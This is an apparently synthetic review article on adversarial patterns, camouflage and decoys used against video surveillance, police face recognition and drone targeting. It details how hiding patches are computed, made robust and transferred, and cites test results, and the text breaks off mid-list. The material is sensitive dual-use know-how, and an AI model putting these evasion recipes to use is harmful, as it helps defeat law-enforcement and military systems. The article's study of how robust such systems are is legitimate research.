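# How well patterns, camouflage and decoys fool surveillance and targeting systems in the field

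## What these systems do and the ways to mislead them

Police forces, railways and armies use software to analyse video, recognise faces and guide weapons. The software relies on machine learning. Engineers train a model on a very large number of labelled images, from which it learns which colours, shapes and textures go with each label. These models make mistakes, and people who want to avoid detection have tried to cause mistakes deliberately with printed patterns, paint, masks and dummies. An adversarial input is anything that someone places in front of a sensor to cause such a mistake.

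People can't bribe a camera to look away, as they sometimes can a soldier or a police officer, but they can sometimes mislead it. Whether misleading a machine can substitute for bribing a person matters most to a weak actor, meaning a person or group with far less money, technology and legal power than the state it faces. Weak actors increasingly face machine enforcers, which are automated systems that find, identify or strike people on behalf of a state. Whether deception can replace bribery depends on what the machine does at each step and on whether a person checks the result.

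### A street camera

Large camera networks produce more video than their staff can watch. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a trial that French law allowed around the 2024 Olympics. The software in the trial alerted operators to events such as a person entering a closed area, and the operators decided how to respond.

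A system that follows people through video usually works in two stages. A detector draws a box around every object it finds in each frame, gives the box a class such as "person" and a confidence score, and discards boxes with low scores. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame into a path. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on self-driving cars, describes the common tracker design. The tracker predicts where an object's next box should be from its past position and speed, then assigns it the new box that best overlaps the prediction. Two thresholds limit the effect of brief detector errors. At 30 frames a second, the recommended settings start a new track only after about 6 frames of steady detection and drop an old one only after about 60 frames without a matching box.

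Missing a person in a single frame has very little effect, but if the detector misses them for two full seconds, the track ends and the software can't raise an alert about them. An operator could still notice the person, but only if they happened to be watching the right screen. If the detector keeps reporting a person who is not there, the operator gets an alert and can dismiss it after looking at the picture. The tracker can also attach one person's path to somebody else, which an operator may well not notice.

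These systems make errors even when no one is trying to mislead them. In the French trial, the Comité d'évaluation rated performance as broadly satisfactory for intrusion and crowd density, but very poor for fires and for people lying on the ground after a fall. It also listed the difficulty of measuring false negatives (events the software missed) as a problem with the evaluation.

### A face search against a watchlist

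Face recognition turns a face image into a list of numbers and compares it with stored faces. London's Metropolitan Police do this live in the street. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, described the procedure in a case about the force's policy. They dismissed the challenge, as Local Government Lawyer reported. The steps are these:

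1. Police choose images of the people they are looking for and put them on a watchlist. Software turns each face into a set of numbers, the "biometric template".
2. Cameras film passers-by. Only part of the camera's view, the "zone of recognition", gives reliable face images.
3. The software makes a template for each passing face and scores its similarity to the templates on the watchlist.
4. If the score exceeds a number set in advance, the software raises an alert. Otherwise it deletes the template at once, and it blurs the face on the officers' screens.
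5. After an alert, trained officers compare the two images and decide whether the match is viable and what to do.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a six-hour deployment in Ilford on 6 January 2026, in which cameras captured an estimated 18,285 faces. The watchlist had 16,843 entries and the threshold was 0.64. There were 12 alerts, all correct, and 7 arrests. Comparing every face with every entry takes about 308 million comparisons, so the threshold has to be strict or officers would spend the day on false alerts. But a strict threshold also makes evasion easier, because a wanted person only has to score below it and doesn't have to look like someone else.

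Officers review every alert, but nobody reviews the faces that produced none, so the human check can catch false alerts but not missed matches. A wanted person whose face is covered, or whose score is slightly too low, gets past unless an officer on the spot recognises them or finds the covering suspicious. That does happen, and the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* tells the public that there will be lots of officers about, but it is ordinary policing done without the software.

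A false alert goes to an officer, who may not correct it. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers who stopped him near London Bridge doubted the match, according to Holgate and Farbey. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

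False alerts of this kind are rare. The force's own figure, in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, is 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people. Eight of the ten alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, an imbalance the force said was not statistically significant. It is much harder to say how often the cameras miss a wanted person. The Metropolitan Police record has columns for true and false alerts but none for misses, so someone who hid successfully would not appear in it.

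### A drone that finds a vehicle

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* divides the work of an AI-equipped drone into navigation, recognition and engagement. For navigation, software compares the ground below with stored maps, so the drone needs no satellite signal. An error sends the drone to the wrong place. For recognition, a neural network marks equipment and people in the video. It can miss a truck or mistake something else for one. The ministry says that its recognition software detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in the video streams of its combat information system, so it misses about three items in ten, whatever the cause.

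To begin an engagement, the pilot locks the drone onto an object by selecting it on the screen while the video link holds. The drone keeps heading for the object after jamming cuts the link, the Kyiv Independent explains. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the drone stores an image of the target and can follow it even if it moves. If the lock slips onto the background or another vehicle after the link is lost, nobody can correct it. The software does not need to recognize the object as a truck to hold this kind of lock, so paint that prevents recognition will not necessarily break it.

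An operator who picks the target can also pick a truck that the software failed to flag. How much this protects against deception depends on how much the operator watches. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes the Hornet, a US-made attack drone used by Ukraine. Its operator selects an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone does the rest. One person could oversee several drones this way, but would then presumably rely more on the flags.

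Some drones now select their final target without an operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators concluded that its operators had programmed it to fly to a chosen place, where it picked the final target itself. Experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia inflicted with no human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which relays the same investigation. Until then both sides had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. No operator can correct a drone like this if it mistakes something else for a target or fails to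 recognise a real one.

### The devices and the errors they aim at

An adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design that someone has computed by adjusting it until a model's output goes wrong. A pattern that covers a limited area is called a patch. The best-known example for surveillance is a wearable patch that Simen Thys and colleagues made in 2019 to hide people from person detectors. In their survey of the field, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) credit this patch with bringing physical attacks to automated surveillance cameras.

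Improvised camouflage changes how an object looks but isn't optimized by computer to fool a model. Russian forces in Ukraine have painted zebra stripes on trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model learned from.

A decoy is an object made so that a system or a person will mistake it for a real target. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

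Occlusion means covering the features a system uses. A face mask, for example, leaves facial recognition software less of the face to compare.

These devices require very different amounts of knowledge. Anyone can put on a mask, but a computed pattern has to be optimized against a model. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) judged that many attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI would be infeasible, partly because the attacker would have to know so much. Established methods that do not target the model were often cheaper and more effective.

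Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the target model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute a pattern directly against it. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. A Londoner, for example, can read in the High Court judgment that the police system went into full operation with an algorithm named NEC-3, but the name doesn't reveal the algorithm's internals. That person would have to compute a pattern against some other model and hope it transfers, meaning that it works against a model, camera or setting other than the one the designer used. Armies can sometimes learn more. Meduza reports that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone had no encryption, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code and see what kinds of targets it had learned to attack.

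Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. A hiding attack makes a system miss what is there (a false negative), and an appearing attack makes it report what is not there (a false positive). In a watchlist search, nobody reviews a successful hiding attack because the system reports no match, whereas an appearing attack produces a match that an officer checks by comparing two photographs. Appearing attacks can still work if they produce enough false detections to distract the operators, as Dela Cruz and colleagues point out. When a drone chooses its own target, nobody checks for either error, and a good decoy makes the side that launched the drone waste a weapon.

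### Fooling a frame and fooling a system

Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that results against single images say little about surveillance, and they classify attacks in four ways:

- Task persistence: whether the system acts on single frames or on evidence that builds up over time, as a tracker does.
- Sensing modality: whether it uses visible light, heat (thermal infrared) or both.
- Physical carrier: what bears the attack, for example a printed patch, a whole garment, a heated element, or clothing that the wearer can switch on.
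- Operational objective: which failure the attacker wants, such as a missed person, a ghost object, a switched identity, or escape from two kinds of sensor at once.

The length of a trial matters most when reading a published attack success rate. The rate is the share of trials in which the system errs as intended, but a trial may be a frame, a passage in front of the camera or a whole mission. For example, to defeat the tracker that drops a track after 60 empty frames, a pattern must hide its wearer in 60 frames in a row. If frames were independent, a pattern that hides its wearer in 98% of them would do this only about 30% of the time (0.98 to the power of 60). At 72%, a rate that Jia and colleagues cite from a road test of stickers against a detector, the chance would be about three in a billion. The true chances are probably a good deal higher, because neighbouring frames look alike and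 a pattern that works from one spot tends to go on working there, but they cannot exceed the per-frame rates.

Attackers can also exploit the way trackers link successive frames. Jia and colleagues tried a second approach, in which the patch erased the correct box and produced a false one slightly to the side. The tracker took the false box for the real car, inferred a sideways movement and went on following a car that was not there. Three consecutive frames were enough for nearly 100% success, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only erased boxes. The tests used 20 clips of recorded driving video, which the researchers altered digitally with full knowledge of the detector. The results show that trackers have a weakness of their own, but not whether a printed patch on a street could exploit it.

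Printed patterns work through colour and contrast, but a thermal camera detects heat, so a shirt that hides its wearer by day may do nothing at night. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend defending against such patterns with sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor before the system decides. Fusion does not guarantee protection, however. The survey lists a patch from 2023 that worked on visible and infrared detectors together, and clothing from 2026 that does so when the wearer activates its heating.

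Dela Cruz and colleagues end with five successive test stages. The first uses digital tests on one model, and the second uses physical tests at short range in a laboratory. The third varies the distance and camera to find the operational envelope, which is the range of distances, angles and scene conditions in which a fixed pattern still works. The fourth requires success against a tracker over many frames, and the fifth adds thermal sensors and attacks that the wearer can switch on. Most papers cover the early stages, but far fewer cover all five.

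### Kinds of evidence

The evidence is easiest to follow starting with theory, which explains why computed patterns work at all and where they should stop working, but cannot predict whether a particular camera will fail. Controlled experiments come next, first on people and objects at ground level and then on vehicles seen from the air. They give the clearest measurements, but the researchers chose the conditions and often knew the models they were trying to fool.

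Tests on commercial products, such as road-sign readers and tracking drones, remove some of that advantage, as do tests of makeup, masks and accessories against face recognition. Records from protests and the war in Ukraine come next. They show what people tried when it mattered, but successful hiding seldom leaves a record, and armies have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Studies of defences follow, because a trick that works once may not work for long. The comparison with the bribed soldier comes last because it depends on all of this.

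## How a pattern is computed and what theory predicts

A neural network turns an image into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs scores such as "person, 0.92". Training sets the multipliers, called weights. To compute an adversarial pattern, a designer keeps the weights fixed and searches for pixel colours that lower the score for the correct label or raise the score for a wrong one.

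### Why small or local changes move the output

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a single-layer model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone raises each input by a tiny amount ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. Every change then raises the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of inputs.

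A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the total changes by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would typically change it by less than 0.03, because most of the individual changes cancel out.

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method. A gradient shows, for every pixel, which way and how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The method shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the model's error. On a one-layer model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each shift was a quarter of the range from black to white, and people could still read the digits.

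The same arithmetic applies to a patch, but over a smaller area. If the patch covers 1% of the image, its pixels have to change about a hundred times as much to change the total by the same amount, which is why wearable patterns tend to be garish.

Real detectors have many layers, and the simple sum describes them only roughly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network behaves like a single linear formula between an image and its altered copy. It found that the network does not, and that the network's output bends more often in the attack direction than in a random direction.

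Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards any regularity that predicts the label, including faint, easily reversed textures that people don't notice. To test this, they altered images very slightly so that a standard model gave them a wrong label, and relabelled the images to match the mistake. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified unaltered images well, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

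In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute this vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can make small changes to many overlapping features at once, and the resulting errors add up. In small test networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network, and they say the field still has no widely accepted explanation.

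### What the designer minimises

The first printed patches targeted classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A sticker can determine that label if the network responds to it more strongly than to anything else in view. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and the classifier's output changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. They expected a detector to report an extra toaster but still report the other objects, so a patch meant to hide a person from a detector needs a different goal.

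Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set that goal for YOLOv2, a fast detector that processes the image in one pass. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. Every box has an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains an object of any kind, and a score for each class. With an input of 416 by 416 pixels, that makes 845 boxes. The designer looks for the pattern with the lowest value of

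L = S + αN + βV

where:

- S is the highest objectness score in the image. One box above the threshold is enough to reveal a person, so lowering the average score would not do.
- N is the non-printability score. For each pixel p in the pattern, it takes the distance to the nearest colour c that a printer can produce, and adds these up: N = Σ min |p − c|. A high value means that the printed colours will differ from the computed ones.
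- V is the total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ: V = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²). Keeping it low favours broad blotches over fine speckle, which a camera tends to blur away.
- α and β are weights that the designer sets by trial.

The computation is a loop:

1. Run the detector on photographs of people to get a box around each person.
2. Paste the current pattern, which starts as random colours, at a fixed place in each box.
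3. Run the detector again and calculate L.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how each pixel of the pattern should change to lower L, change the pixels slightly, and repeat.

How well a patch works depends heavily on which of the detector's scores it is designed to lower. Thys and colleagues pasted their patches digitally into test photographs and measured how many of the previously detected people the detector still found. Patches designed to lower the objectness score left 26% of them detected. Those designed to lower only the score for the class "person" left 78%, not much better than a patch of random noise, which left 87%. Patches designed to lower the class score also tended to resemble other objects, and one looked like a teddy bear.

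The evidence on the other two terms, printability and smoothness, is mixed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, kept the printability weight at 0.01 and varied the smoothness weight. With no smoothness term, the patch reduced the detector's objectness scores by 33%. Weights of 1.0 and 2.5 reduced them by about 80%. At a weight of 40, the pattern was almost a single colour and the reduction fell to 47%. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, saw only small effects from either term when they placed patches in computer reconstructions of real scenes and moved the viewpoint. Their patches were meant to force a particular wrong label, a different task, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

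### Making the pattern survive the camera

A pattern computed for one exact image usually fails after it is printed and photographed. But in 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed that altered images could still fool a classifier when printed and photographed roughly straight on with a phone. Other researchers soon found that changing the viewpoint often destroyed the effect. In 2017 Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used posters and stickers to make models misread stop signs. At the end of that year, Brown and colleagues introduced a patch that worked against any background.

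The standard solution comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who named it expectation over transformation. The designer lists the ways in which the camera's view may vary and minimises the average loss over all of them. For a hiding pattern, the objective becomes

L = E[S(x, t)] + αN + βV

where x is a random photograph, t is a random combination of size, angle, lighting and noise, and E is the average over both. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program draws a fresh sample at each step. Thys and colleagues, for example, rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, scaled it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast.

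Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle and 2 as a turtle. It had labelled an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time. A baseball patterned to be labelled an espresso was less effective, with 59 photographs labelled as an espresso and 10 as a baseball.

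Averaging means that one fixed set of colours has to work in every condition on the list. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally required a stronger, more visible alteration. The range is also limited, and Brown and colleagues told readers who wanted to print their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

Yuan and Zhang tested the parts of their training method separately. Without expectation over transformation, their patches had almost no effect away from the original viewpoint. Geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective, gave most of the benefit. Blur and noise alone gave almost none, and very wide ranges of transformation were not consistently better than wide ones. Woo and Lee found no clear benefit from simulated weather either. When they added rain, fog and snow to the training images for a patch laid around a car, the patch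 reduced objectness scores by 79% instead of 86%, but it lowered the detector's overall accuracy slightly more.

### Why patterns transfer between models

Theory gives some reason to expect that a pattern computed on a substitute model can work on the real one. Ilyas and colleagues argue that models trained on similar images learn the same fragile regularities. If so, a pattern that exploits them in one model should affect the others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in artificial networks, the rate at which attacks transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal arrangements of features became more alike.

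The same reasoning predicts weak transfer between models of different design, and Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, found much of what it predicts. They computed clothing patterns against five detectors and tested each pattern on the others:

- A pattern made for YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of trials.
- Patterns made for YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, in only 4% to 30%.
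- Patterns made for YOLO models succeeded against D-DETR, a detector of the transformer type, in 16% to 62%. In the other direction the rate was about 74%.

These figures are rough guides at best. Another comparison in the same paper gives 79% for a YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, far above the range in the list. Newer YOLO detectors were also harder to fool. YOLOv8 still found 64% of people when tested against the YOLOv2 pattern, and YOLOv12 found 92%.

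Results in other studies vary just as widely. Thys and colleagues said that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, especially on photographs with simple backgrounds. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), patterns tested across several YOLO models lowered average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, by about 37% relative to plain reference patterns.

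Patches made for a different task transfer poorly. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches made for image classifiers lowered the accuracy score of YOLOv8, an object detector, only from 36.7 to 33.4. With added image noise the score fell to 15.9, but part of that drop came from the noise itself, which harms a detector even without a patch.

Designers can improve the odds that a pattern fools an unfamiliar model by computing it against several models at once. Brown and colleagues computed a pattern against four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. They also tested a printed sticker against a phone app they had not designed it for. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

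### What knowledge of the model is worth

Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of attacker knowledge. At all but the highest level, the attacker had to build a substitute model.

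| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, and even the least informed attacker reduced the network's accuracy to little better than that. An attacker with full knowledge lowered it by only ten more percentage points. When the researchers blurred the pictures used to train the least informed attacker's substitute model, the network's accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 20%.

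A printed pattern can't be expected to do the same. The attacker could change every pixel of the digital image, whereas a shirt covers only part of one person and can't alter the background. The altered image also didn't have to be printed, or filmed through a lens from a hundred metres away. The pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels and show one object each, so the object's location and apparent size were not an issue.

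The substitute models were also unusually good. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's model may have closely resembled the target. Even the attacker with "no knowledge" knew the type of network and the kind of pictures, and got only details such as the number of layers wrong. The target was also much less accurate than public models for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues present the figures as an illustration and advise the US military to repeat the test on its own systems. Their printed patches did much worse from the air and stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet.

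### How many pixels a pattern fills

Distance limits how many pixels a pattern fills in a camera's image. Huang and colleagues used a Hikvision surveillance camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 87.6 degrees. Ignoring lens distortion, the scene at a distance of d metres is 2 × d × tan(43.8°), or about 1.92 × d, metres wide. A pattern one metre wide, facing the camera, therefore fills about 1,000 ÷ d pixels across.

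Many detectors then shrink the picture. Huang and colleagues computed their patterns for an input 416 pixels wide. Scaling the whole frame down to that width leaves about a fifth of the pixels in each direction.

| Distance | Width of scene | Pixels across the pattern | Pixels across after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 19 m | 100 | 22 |
| 50 m | 96 m | 20 | 4 |
| 200 m | 384 m | 5 | 1 |

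At 10 metres the detector receives a recognisable version of the design. At 50 metres it receives about 19 pixels in total, and at 200 metres a single blended colour, whatever the design. The patch made by Thys and colleagues was about 40 centimetres wide, so it would lose the same amount of detail at less than half these distances.

The person also shrinks in the image, so a pattern that has lost its detail may be on somebody the detector would have missed anyway. When Huang and colleagues filmed a wearer walking from 5 to 30 metres away, detection mostly got worse with distance. They explain that a smaller, noisier image of a person is easier to suppress. The calculation doesn't give the exact distance at which that advantage ends, but it does show that the pattern must eventually stop affecting detection.

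The camera's owner also chooses the lens. With a field of view of 8.8 degrees, the same pattern would fill about 62 pixels at 200 metres. The camera would then pick up the design's detail again, but the detector would also get a much better view of the person. Even with more pixels, the pattern may fail. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that patches computed on low-resolution pictures usually perform poorly in high-resolution driving scenes.

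### The chance of staying hidden

If a pattern hides its wearer in a share q of frames, and every frame is an independent trial, the chance of staying hidden for n frames is q to the power n. At 25 frames a second, a ten-second walk past a camera takes 250 frames. A pattern that works in 99% of frames would hide its wearer for the whole walk about 8% of the time, and one that works in 99.9% about 78% of the time. To have an even chance of hiding its wearer throughout, a pattern must work in 99.7% of frames. Zhang and colleagues made a similar calculation for a vehicle filmed at 30 frames a second and found that the detector would still identify it once every 3.3 seconds if the pattern hid it in 99% of frames.

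They note that this assumes uncorrelated errors. In real video, successes and failures come in runs, and how much this matters depends on where the failures fall. Take a pattern that works in 98% of frames on average:

- If every frame is independent, the wearer stays hidden for all 250 frames in 0.6% of walks.
- If the pattern works throughout 98% of walks and fails throughout the rest, the figure is 98%.
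- If it never fails except during a ten-frame turn, when each frame is an even bet, the figure is 0.1%.

The wearer therefore benefits if the pattern works better on some walks than on others, but is worse off if every walk includes a moment when it works poorly. Both seem likely in practice. The detector found people in Huang and colleagues' patterned clothing in about 9% of frames when they stood still and 36% when they walked, because moving limbs hide and fold the pattern.

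The formula also assumes that one detection is enough to give the wearer away. The tracker settings that Jia and colleagues describe require about six detected frames in a row to start a track. If errors are independent, even a pattern that hides its wearer in 72% of frames would let a track start in only about 8% of ten-second walks. Correlated errors make a track more likely to start, because clustered detections are more likely to reach six in a row. Once a track exists, it takes about 60 missed frames in a row to end it, so clustered misses help the wearer.

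Huang and colleagues tried to produce such runs deliberately. Their objective includes an added term that covers eight consecutive frames and penalises a detection more heavily the longer the run of misses it breaks. In a simulated street crossing, the longest run of misses against YOLOv2 was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29, well short of 60. In separate tests with trackers, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74 with DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 with ByteTrack, both of which depend on a detector. It grew only from 6 frames to 8 with SiamRPN++, which instead follows a target by comparing each new frame with a stored image of it.

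## Controlled tests of printed patterns on people and objects

Researchers first tried these patterns on people in 2019. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it worked quite well in the right position, but published footage without a success rate. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) describes a shirt whose pattern allowed for wrinkling cloth. The shirt hid walking people from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames, compared with 74% in digital tests. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, printed patterns on sweatshirts, which hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of their photographs but did not transfer well to other detectors. On their project page, University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak*, the team still advertised a pullover that evades "most common object detectors". Team member Tom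 Goldstein, answering questions from the public as tomgoldsteincs, said that any fixed pattern stops working once someone adds it to the detector's training data, although a designer can then make a new one. Siva Kumar and Anderson wrote in *AI SECURITY*, an excerpt from their 2023 book on attacks against machine learning, that the sweater works "only in a controlled setting" and is generally ineffective against real surveillance.

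### What printing costs

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much less effective a patch is when printed than when added digitally. They computed patches for five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They filmed each object from half a metre away, with and without a printed patch, and also pasted the patches into the pictures digitally. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in the object.

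| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

A patch that lowers a detector's confidence score hides the object only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden an object in two of the ten cases and the printed patches in none. The lowest score with a printed patch was 0.58, for the cup. YOLOv3's confidence score for the potted plant was slightly higher with a printed patch (0.87) than without one (0.81).

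Biton and colleagues blame printed colours and camera noise. They compared digital patches with photographs of the printed copies and found that 99% of the pixels differed, even with a professional printer that cost about $35,000. This difference is less significant than it seems, because the count includes every change in a pixel, however small. When they photographed an unchanged scene twice, 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels also differed.

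Wu and colleagues had already tried to separate the causes using "paper dolls". They printed 20 photographs, put small printed patches on the figures in them, and photographed the result. This removed the wrinkles and most of the difference in texture between a patch and its surroundings, yet the patches worked only slightly better than full-size posters. They concluded that most of the loss of effectiveness happens in the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing, which suggests that a better printer would not help much.

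Biton and colleagues probably measured a larger loss than a careful designer would see, because they ran two existing attacks from a public software library at default settings. They were also arguing for a different method, in which a projector tries out patterns on the object itself. The designers of the T-shirt modelled both the printer's colours and the movement of cloth, and lost 17 percentage points between the digital and physical tests. Without the cloth model, the shirt hid its wearer in only 37% of frames. The patch by Thys and colleagues, printed on the same kind of shirt, hid the wearer in 18%. But Wu and colleagues found that a similar cloth model made their patterns worse, and suspected that it made the optimisation too difficult.

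### Cut-outs and volunteers

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to make patches that lose less detail with distance by building them from a few thousand small regions of uniform colour, called superpixels. The program adjusts the shape and colour of each region as it optimises the patch. In digital tests, their better patch cut YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100% to 16%, while the patch by Thys and colleagues cut it to 25%.

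They also thought that most physical tests were too loosely controlled to compare patches, so they designed a stricter one. They stood life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and displayed the patterns on a flat screen in front of them, so that every pattern had the same size, position and background. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below, and averaged the highest detection scores from each frame. A black screen and a screen of random noise served as controls.

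The superpixel patches lowered the scores more than the older patch in most positions, and some still worked at steep angles. But all the computed patterns tended to lose their effect with distance. The results were also erratic, with large spikes that Bagley and colleagues could not fully explain. A screen gives off its own light and needs no printing, so a paper or cloth version would probably have done worse.

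The patches worked much less well on real people. Volunteers moved, turned and stretched out their limbs, and the patches failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions. Bagley and colleagues give no success rate for these trials, but they say even the best patches remain sensitive to lighting and to the wearer's pose, position and orientation. Part of the reason may be that they built on a program by Thys and colleagues that always pastes the patch at the centre of the person. When the patch made by Thys and colleagues failed in digital tests, it was usually off centre.

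These tests were against YOLOv2, the detector for which the researchers had computed the patches. They also ran physical tests against other detectors, but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported".

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports far more success. Its patch, TriPatch, attacks three parts of a detector at once: the confidence scores, the position of the boxes, and the step that removes overlapping boxes. Volunteers wore it in offices, corridors and places with cluttered backgrounds, and the paper states that the detector completely failed to find them. In a more systematic test, the researchers ran 20 trials of a printed patch 24 centimetres square at each combination of three distances and three angles, 180 in all. They report high success, strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera,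 and acceptable success at 30° to either side.

The distances, however, were 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The paper calls 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, but few street cameras are that close to the people they film. Through the Hikvision camera that Huang and colleagues used, the patch would be about 160 pixels wide at 1.5 metres and 24 at 10 metres, before the detector shrinks the picture. The paper also doesn't name the detector in this test or give the number of volunteers. With only 20 trials, even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. The test shows that such a patch can work on a person standing very close to the camera, but it gives little evidence of how well the patch would work on a street.

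A paper from the same month, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), makes a similar claim about the detectors in self-driving cars. It reports consistently high success rates for printed patches placed in real scenes.

### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang argue that a single success rate is the wrong way to describe a printed pattern, because the answer depends so heavily on where the camera is. They propose to measure the operational envelope instead, and define it as

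E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here Θ is the set of viewing conditions under which the same pattern is tested. Each condition θ specifies the camera's direction, its position relative to the object, and its zoom and framing. S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails.

Mapping an envelope with real photographs would mean repeating the whole experiment for every pattern and place. Their system, AdvScene, does most of the work inside a computer model of a real scene:

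1. Someone photographs the scene without a pattern from many sides. Software turns the photographs into a three-dimensional model made of small, soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting.
2. The researchers choose one view, the anchor view, and compute a pattern for it with an existing method.
3. The program attaches the pattern to the object in the model. It recolours blobs that are already there and adds new ones for fine detail, with penalties if they drift off the surface or alter the rest of the scene.
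4. The program renders the scene from other viewpoints, and the target model classifies each picture or looks for the object in it.

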